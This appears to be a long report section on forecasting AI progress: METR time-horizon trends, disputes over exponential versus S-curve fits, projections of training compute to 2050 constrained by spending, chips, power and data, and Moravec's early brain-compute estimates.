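Regression and the random walk both tie progress to the calendar. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft, ties it to production: the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, wrote it as a random walk too:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω(x(t) − x(t−1)) + η(t)

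Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, η is the shock, and ω, which is negative, sets how steeply costs fall. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, costs change by ωr every year, so Wright's law gives the same forecast as a trend in time, with the same error variance. Production grew fairly steadily for most of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues tested, and the two methods did about equally well. The test gave Wright's law some advantage by supplying the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

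Wright's law and a trend in time give different forecasts when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. Suppose costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which has been doubling every two years. If that continues, both methods predict that costs in 24 years will be about 7 percent of today's. If cumulative production instead doubles every four years, Wright's law predicts 26 percent, while the trend in time still predicts 7 percent. Estimating what would happen if the world bought far fewer AI chips than expected therefore requires something like Wright's law.

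But we can use the law to answer that question only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues note that falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell more. War production is a useful test because governments at war were not ordering equipment in response to lower costs. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War in which production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to lower costs. If chips are similar, a slowdown in production would slow the fall in their cost, but by less than Wright's law implies.

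### How the window changes the slope

The hindcasts support using the longest record available. This assumes that the underlying growth rate has not changed, and forecasters disagree about whether that is true of AI.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives three doubling times for METR's time horizon: about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can.) Greenblatt thought the 2025 figure might reflect a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with slower progress since. He forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years.

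The choice of doubling time moderately affects forecasts for a few years ahead. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, 6.2 doublings short of one working month (167 hours). Models would reach that horizon in early 2029 if the doubling time were 210 days, and in late 2027 if it were 135 days. Over 24 years, the same two rates give time horizons that differ by a factor of almost ten million.

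The estimate for 2025 also changed. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at about three and a half months, or 107 days. Stronger models had come out since August, and METR had changed its tasks. An estimate based on a few months of data can shift this much because one or two releases determine the slope. The random walk formula cannot give an error range for so short a window, since the version that allows for an estimated K needs at least four yearly changes.

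Fitting a trend over a longer window can hide a real change in its slope. When METR combined its old estimates for models from before 2023 with new estimates for later ones, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points followed a straight line slightly less closely. A forecaster who prefers the recent slope should have a reason besides the bend, such as a new training method that arrived at the same time. One plausible candidate is OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Without a way to tell whether that effect will last, a forecaster should publish the forecasts from both windows.

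### Cotra's one-year forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would bring that to a little under 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

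The random walk formula gives nearly the same range. METR's record contains about seven yearly changes, so with K at 0.5, the standard deviation one year ahead is 0.5 × √(1 + 1/7), or 0.53. This puts the 20th and 80th percentiles around her median at 15 and 38 hours.

Weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but it accounted for more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year.

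The 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to 16 months of growth at 131 days per doubling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how easily the estimate changes. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public research tasks. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cannot lower the model's success rate, but it lowered the estimate to 9 hours. With no odd failures on easy tasks to fit, the success curve fell more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

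Cotra also had evidence that did not depend on the fitted curve. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she guessed that the horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Recent growth rates fit that guess better than they fit the January forecast. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would reach about 100 hours by the end of December.

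With a median of 24 hours, the chance of a result above 100 hours was less than half a percent if K was 0.5 and about 9 percent if K was 1. We cannot tell from a single forecast whether the noise was larger than assumed or the growth rate had changed, but Cotra's range now looks too narrow, as does an error range for time horizons that uses a K of 0.5.

### When an S-curve becomes visible

Everything so far assumes exponential growth. The common objection, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts it, is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", or S-curves. The essay accepts this as technically true, since every process meets some limit, and gives the airspeed record as a technological example. But a forecaster also needs to know when the curve will bend, and early data give very little information about that.

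The usual S-curve is the logistic function, a ceiling multiplied by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x rises steadily with time. When x is very negative, σ(x) is almost equal to the exponential e^x. Dividing σ(x) by e^x gives exactly 1 − σ(x), so a curve at 10 percent of its ceiling is only 10 percent below its early exponential trend. At half its ceiling, the curve is a factor of two below that trend and reaches its inflection point, after which the yearly gains shrink.

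The typical error in METR's recent horizons is also a factor of two, so the result for a single model could not reveal the slowdown much before the inflection. Results from several successive models would reveal it somewhat sooner. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve for a related reason. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

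Apparent slowdowns can also be temporary. In their review of earlier work, Singh and colleagues conclude that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves, but that the pattern does not last in long records. In one case they cite, progress had flattened for components from particular firms but not for the technology as a whole.

### The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

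In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the turning point had already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection on June 6, 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

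These results depend heavily on how the error is measured. METR minimizes the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two adds the same amount to the total for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-4's horizon is roughly 5 minutes and GPT-5's is roughly 137 minutes. In minutes, predicting double the horizon for GPT-4 adds about 25 to the sum of squares, while a 10 percent miss on GPT-5 adds about 188. With logarithms, the doubling adds about 50 times as much as the 10 percent miss.

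A fit in hours therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. From September 2024 to November 2025, the horizons in hours rose in a nearly straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does. Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is a percentage of its length. An error of half an hour is enormous for GPT-4 but negligible for Opus 4.6. The comparison of errors was also uneven, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they scored METR's exponential in hours although METR had fitted it to logarithms.

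Ge and colleagues also tested each curve in-sample, on the same points they had used to fit it. The logistic curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential two, and extra flexibility improves an in-sample fit even when it makes forecasts worse. Fifteen models were too few to hold some back for testing. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, though the conference version has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

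Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection, and then levels off. An exponential trend may therefore consist of separate advances that each run out, and it continues only if new ones keep arriving. They dated the inflection of the base models to November 2024 and that of reasoning to June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened.

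Later measurements contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, which the fit puts at June 6. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the fitted ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. METR had already added Opus 4.5, at about five hours, seven weeks before the paper's date. GPT-5's horizon is 55 percent longer on METR's newer tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that, at 12 hours, but its interval was too wide to show that the model exceeds the ceiling.

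In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and, on the same day, issued a warning about measurements above 16 hours. It would have had little need for that warning if horizons had levelled off at seven hours. The November update, which used longer tasks, still found exponential growth on work that a program can check, Newsroom America reported. That result is also evidence against the combined model's forecast, though only about four months had passed since the model's curve was supposed to flatten. These results do not refute the argument that exponential growth depends on a supply of new advances, because nobody has yet observed a long period without a new advance.

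### Growth faster than exponential

The trend could also bend upwards, with each doubling quicker than the last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's version 1.1 results with a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and all four fit about equally well. Their forecasts are far apart:

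| Shape of growth | 50 percent horizon of one month | 50 percent horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, also faster in this fit | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
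| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

*Mean date, with the 95 percent interval in brackets.*

The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human working times as exact. The first three shapes differ by only ten months on when models reach a one-month horizon, but by two and a half years on the longer horizon. Each curve's interval assumes that the curve has the right shape, so a forecaster should publish results for several shapes and state the weight given to each.

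Even a slight upward bend in the trend would greatly change a forecast for 2050. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − d. With a first doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would become infinite in four and a half years if d were 0.92, and in 18 years, still well before 2050, if d were 0.98. Over ten doublings, a d of 0.98 shortens the doubling time by only 18 percent, half the percentage difference between Greenblatt's figures of 210 and 135 days. A bend that small is indistinguishable from noise in METR's data.

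The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising this parameter from 0.92 to 1, with the other settings at their defaults, delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from July 2034 to after 2045. METR (2026) sees a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length. But it notes that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

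## Projecting computing power to 2050

The training compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another 24 years of fivefold growth would give 3 × 10^43 FLOP in 2050. But the cost of the largest runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If such a run costs $500 million today and its cost keeps rising at that rate, the one in 2050 would cost more than 20 million times the world's output that year.

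Extending the trend line for training compute to 2050 fails because rising spending produced most of the past growth, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. A forecaster therefore has to split training compute into parts and project each one up to its own limit.

### The parts of the growth

Training compute equals the cost of a run multiplied by the computing work each dollar buys. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold.

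Another way is to track the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. According to the 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 of the newer H100s. The essay's forecast for 2026 was 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The number of chips thus roughly doubled each year, while the peak speed of each chip grew about 1.7-fold a year.

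According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the power that frontier training runs draw has grown 2.1-fold a year and the energy they use about threefold, so run length must have grown about 1.4-fold a year.

| Part | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on one run | 3.5× |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49× |
| Number of chips | 2.1× |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.7× |
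| Length of the run | 1.4×, but may have stopped |

The first two rows multiply to about five, and so do the last three. Multiplying all five would count the same growth twice.

Longer training runs will contribute almost nothing to growth in training compute by 2050. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a developer who starts later can overtake one whose run takes too long. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the trend toward longer runs would reach this limit around 2027. *AI in 2030* cites reports that runs have already settled at about two months. A 100-day run could become only 2.7 times longer before reaching nine months. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

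### What has slowed in chips, and what has not

For decades, shrinking a transistor also cut the power it needed, roughly in proportion to its area, so engineers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without producing more heat. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, and Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Transistor density kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since gone up. Moore originally framed his law in terms of cost, and by that measure it ended about 15 years ago. Constantin, writing in 2023, expected shrinking itself to stop by about 2030, because heat makes very small transistors switch at random and finer patterns are hard to draw with light.

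AI chips have kept improving anyway. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025 this ratio rose 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of generation are a poor basis for a 24-year forecast, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or 49 percent a year. *AI in 2030* uses a lower rate of 30 percent a year, and *Slowdown After 2028* uses about 40 percent.

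Specialised designs account for part of the gain. Constantin cites Google's third-generation TPU, a chip built for neural networks, which was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100 although Google made it with an older process. Packaging also helps. Each Blackwell package joins two pieces of silicon, and manufacturers stack memory in layers beside the processor so that data can move along more connections at once.

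Lower precision is a third source of gains. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 can do about twice as many operations per second: the H100's peak rises from 990 trillion to 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure excludes this gain because it is based on a measure that multiplies operations by the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would multiply the FLOP count by about four, but only once. With fewer bits per number, a FLOP in 2050 may also be less precise than a FLOP today.

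One forecast of a chip limit has already failed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. Constantin calculated that if these trends continued, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, though she acknowledged that better use of memory might relax the limit. Training Grok 4 has since taken about 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

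### Electricity

The largest training runs used a little over 0.1 gigawatts of power in 2025. If the trend continues, they will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the biggest power plants generate. *AI in 2030* says that a single site may not get this much power in time, but that developers have begun to train one model across several data centers. They can also build their own gas plants, or solar farms with batteries.

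Construction time is a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), energy makes up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of a training run, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by at most about 6 percent. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*.

The total power supply for AI sets a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) added up the power demand from every notable training run in three scenarios for 2030. The median scenario needed about 50 gigawatts and the aggressive one 700. Forecasts of the total supply for AI in 2030 center on about 100 gigawatts, which would be enough for the median scenario but not for the aggressive one unless far more capacity is built. Epoch AI reached the 50-gigawatt figure after lowering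 the assumed cost of the cluster for the largest run from $300 billion to $200 billion, because the original assumption required too much power.

### Chip factories

Training runs have been able to grow faster than chip production because each one uses a small part of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* puts the share at about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while a run is under way, which leaves room for a 40-fold increase. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, a single run would use every AI chip in the world after about five years, or around 2030. Developers also need chips to serve their customers, so growth in training compute would have to slow before then.

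Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a similar calculation for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

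Larger expansions of that supply take longer. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes two years and building a new factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time between the decision to build and the first results. If investors wait for those results before committing more, a trillion-dollar cluster that would be built by around 2030 if the trend continued is delayed until about 2035.

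This depends on how patient investors are and how fast builders work, and both have exceeded the analysis's assumptions. The analysis put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now reports threefold growth for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The analysis also projected that Meta's Hyperion data center would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but *Trends in AI* now projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. A five-year delay therefore looks too long, although nobody has yet had to build new factories mainly for AI.

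### Data

Language models learn from tokens, which are short pieces of text. *AI in 2030* estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, and that the largest runs could use all of it before 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date by working out how much text a run needs. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The essay estimates that the best ratio for such a model may be about 240 tokens per active parameter, which gives:

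tokens needed = √(240 × compute / 6)

A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. Two recent models were trained on 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, so they could nearly supply enough tokens for the smaller run but probably not for the larger one. At 10^33 FLOP, the formula requires 200 times as many tokens as the highest estimate for all public text.

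Developers can get around the shortage by training on images and video, which might increase the stock of data tenfold, or by having models generate data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, began its R1 model's reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model produced trillions of tokens while working on them. *Slowdown After 2028* doubted that this kind of training creates new abilities, because some experiments suggested that it mostly brings out what a model already learned. Later progress weakens that objection. According to *Trends in AI*, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Running out of text will change how developers use compute and may reduce what they gain from it, but it gives them no reason to stop buying chips.

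### Money

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the most expensive runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This is the amortized cost, which includes only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up. The cluster itself costs many times more. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, the cost only doubled each year, well below the 3.5-fold growth in *Trends in AI*. But companies do not disclose the compute behind their newest closed models, so the chart may lack the most expensive runs.

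The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and unreleased models. Final runs made up 12 percent of R&D compute spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. If these shares hold, a company that spends 1 percent of world output on one final run has to spend another 3 to 9 percent on the rest of its R&D compute.

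*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the AI industry as a whole would be investing in chips and data centers at an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US output. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing 70 percent a year. If AI investment grew at that rate for four more years, it would reach about 6 percent of world output by 2030. The cloud companies have so far paid for most of their investment out of profits. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or use savings.

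Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, calculated that if the trend continued, by the mid-2030s the hardware for one training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. He told Fortune (2024) that to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

### Energy per operation

In the 2040s, the physical limits of chips may constrain computing power more than budgets do. *AI in 2030* cites a 2023 theoretical study that found room for at least a 50-fold improvement in present chip technology. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, they would reach a 50-fold gain in about 12 years, by the mid-2030s.

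A limit on energy per operation also limits price-performance. Suppose that electricity is 2 to 6 percent of the cost of a run, its price stays the same, and chips become 50 times more efficient. Even if the chips themselves were free, a dollar would buy only 830 to 2,500 times as much computing as today. Growth of 1.3-fold a year for 24 years gives a factor of about 540, which is below that range. Growth of 1.4-fold gives 3,200 and growth of 1.49-fold gives 14,000, which are both above it. To keep up the current pace until 2050, engineers would have to get well past the 50-fold improvement that the study gives as a minimum, or electricity would have to become much cheaper.

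Computation has a minimum energy use that no change of material removes. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. An H100 draws 700 watts for about 10^15 operations per second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is 240 million times Landauer's bound. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the remaining gap is a factor of 240,000, and efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year would close it around 2060. The bound therefore leaves room for a new kind of switch to continue the trend to 2050, but present transistors probably can't sustain it that long. Optical switches and other replacements exist in laboratories, but Constantin considers them unproven.

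### A worked projection

A common way to project training compute is to start with a run that costs $1 billion and assume the cost grows 2.5-fold a year until it reaches 1 percent of world output. If world output, now about $120 trillion, grows 3 percent a year, this takes eight years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and any faster growth in compute has to come from better price-performance.

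Poleg's chart suggests a lower starting cost, so take $500 million for 2026. This delays the ceiling by only nine months. With Epoch AI's 3.5-fold growth instead of 2.5-fold, the run would get there in a little over six years. For 2050 this makes no difference, because once spending has reached its ceiling, the total depends only on three things:

compute in 2050 = ceiling × world output in 2050 × FLOP per dollar in 2050

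World output in 2050 would be $244 trillion at 3 percent growth. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost $500 million, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP today. (The starting cost does matter here: at $1 billion, a dollar would buy half as much and every total below would halve.)

| Most that one run can cost, as a share of world output | Year spending reaches it | Price-performance 1.3× a year | 1.4× a year | 1.49× a year |
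|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2030 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 7.8 × 10^31 | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| 0.1% | 2032 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 7.8 × 10^32 | 3.5 × 10^33 |
| 1% | 2035 | 1.3 × 10^33 | 7.8 × 10^33 | 3.5 × 10^34 |

*Training compute of the largest run in 2050, in FLOP. Dates assume 2.5-fold growth in spending from $500 million in 2026.*

Total compute rises in proportion to the spending ceiling. Across the table, the choice of ceiling changes the total 100-fold and the choice of price-performance changes it 26-fold, so a forecaster who considers only budgets neglects a large part of the uncertainty.

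Several of these cells are hard to believe. Even with chips 50 times as efficient as the H100, a run of 7.8 × 10^33 FLOP would use about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than the roughly 23,000 the whole world now uses in a year. A ceiling of 1 percent of world output also implies that the developer spends several more percent on research compute. With a ceiling of 0.1 percent, a developer that puts a tenth of its research compute into the final run would spend 1 percent of world output on research compute in total, which is large but conceivable, since the entire industry now invests about that much. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the largest run in 2050 under this lower ceiling would use between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP, or roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million times as much as Grok 4. Random shocks would widen the range.

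An older projection by Epoch AI is much higher. It extended the trend in training compute directly, without modeling cost, and assumed that compute would keep doubling every six months, as it was then, for another 8 to 18 years before slowing to Moore's law. Its median for 2050 was 10^35.3 FLOP, with a range from 10^31.8 to 10^38.9. Epoch AI presented this as an exercise in extending trends and did not expect it to predict well. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the median run would cost about $57 trillion, or 23 percent of world output in 2050. For 2025, however, the projection was too low. It gave at most 10^26.1 FLOP, and Grok 4 used nearly four times that. The trend continued at full speed for longer than the projection allowed, but that is little evidence of how it will end.

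### Growth to 2030, and the slowdown after 2028

*AI in 2030* looks only five years ahead and expects training compute to keep growing four to five times a year. The largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. The report finds no obstacle in power, chips, data or investment that clearly stops the trend before 2030. The main uncertainty is whether investors will keep paying, and the report's case that they will is based on revenue. AI companies' sales had been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

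*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* also uses $200 billion as its median cost for the largest cluster. The cost is $30 billion in its conservative scenario, where progress disappoints, and $1 trillion in its aggressive one. In the median scenario, investment grows only 20 percent a year after 2030. Extending that growth to 2050, with price-performance improving 1.3-fold a year, gives about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, which is within the range from the worked projection. The cluster would cost $7.7 trillion by then, about 3 percent of world output.

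*Slowdown After 2028* accepts most of the growth up to 2028 and projects what follows. By its figures, the computing speed of the largest training systems grew 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it rules out unless AI has become a huge commercial success. If spending stops growing after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

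Some readers of the essay objected that Nvidia earns large profits on each chip, so competition could force prices down if demand stopped growing. That could happen only once, and removing a margin equal to 60 percent of a system's cost would cut just under three years from the 22. Another commenter multiplied growth in chip production (1.3-fold a year) by growth in the performance of a given area of silicon (1.2-fold) and got 1.56-fold, which would bring the second 2,000-fold forward to about 2045. But developers would still have to pay for the additional chips, and the essay assumes that their budgets have stopped growing. Letting budgets rise with the economy at 3 percent a year would save less than two years.

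Large AI revenues would change the projection more. The essay predicts a slowdown only if AI does not become a transformative success, and *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling output on half of all remote work could raise GDP by 7 to 10 percent. At 1.4-fold a year, price-performance takes about seven years to rise tenfold, so each tenfold rise in the spending ceiling brings every later level of compute forward by seven years. If revenue paid for $1.4 trillion systems instead of $140 billion ones, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute would come around 2043.

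If the economy grows at 3 percent a year, no amount of revenue can sustain the old pace until 2050. Spending that starts at $140 billion in 2028 and rises 2.5-fold a year would pass world output around 2036. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reaches the same conclusion by looking at the industry. Once the leading companies have absorbed the available chips, perhaps around 2029, fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which the economy could support only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. The essay's date of 2050 therefore depends on one assumption about revenue, and the slowdown is a much safer prediction than its date.

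### Construction and spending in 2026

So far, construction has kept up with both forecasts. *Slowdown After 2028* forecast that a training system in 2026 would run at about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year and close to the essay's rate.

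The plans for 2028 are less certain to keep up with the trend. Hyperion would have a capacity of 3.7 million H100 equivalents, two and a half times that of Colossus 2, after 14 months. Doubling every seven months would quadruple capacity over that period. The essay's $140 billion system for 2028 corresponds to about 15 million H100 equivalents. These gaps are only a weak sign of slowing, because another company may build something larger than Hyperion and a developer can combine several sites.

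Chip sales show a clearer change. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even 2.5-fold growth is half the growth rate of training compute, so the largest training runs can stay on trend only by using a bigger share of the supply.

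Revenue has grown much faster than *AI in 2030* assumed, at least for one company. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. The company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth gives investors a reason to invest more than the essay's $140 billion. But the cloud companies that build most of the data centers are nearing the limit of what they can fund with their own cash.

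Training runs are the hardest part to check. In mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was still that of Grok 4, released a year earlier. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and there were data centers capable of it. Developers may have trained such a model without disclosing its compute, or they may have used the extra chips for experiments and for serving customers.

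## Turning computing power into dates for AI capabilities

The largest training run in 2050 may use 10^32 or 10^33 FLOP, but a planner needs to know what such a run could produce. Forecasters usually estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI with a given capability, project how much compute a developer could afford in each year, and calculate the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

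Both amounts have to be in the same unit. To allow for better algorithms, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 10^27 in 2020 terms. *Transformative AI and Compute* splits the supply into three factors:

effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms

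Forecasters can at least reason about the limits on spending and price. The gain from better algorithms and the computing power a capability requires are much harder to estimate, and they account for most of the disagreement about dates.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the speed of the brain

Early forecasters compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina because he could compare its function with that of a computer program. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

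Moravec's first estimate was much lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought matching the brain would take 10^12 operations per second, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could build such a machine in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer would take 20 years, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10^14 and expected a $1,000 computer to meet it by about 2030.

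His hardware dates have held up well. The best supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few trillion instructions per second, which met his 1970s target on time. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could perform about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, beating the target from the 1980s at less than a tenth of the price. Nvidia began selling a card that performs about 10^14 for $2,000 in January 2025, so his date of 2030 for a $1,000 machine looks safe. (These are peak arithmetic speeds, a generous way to count Moravec's instructions.)

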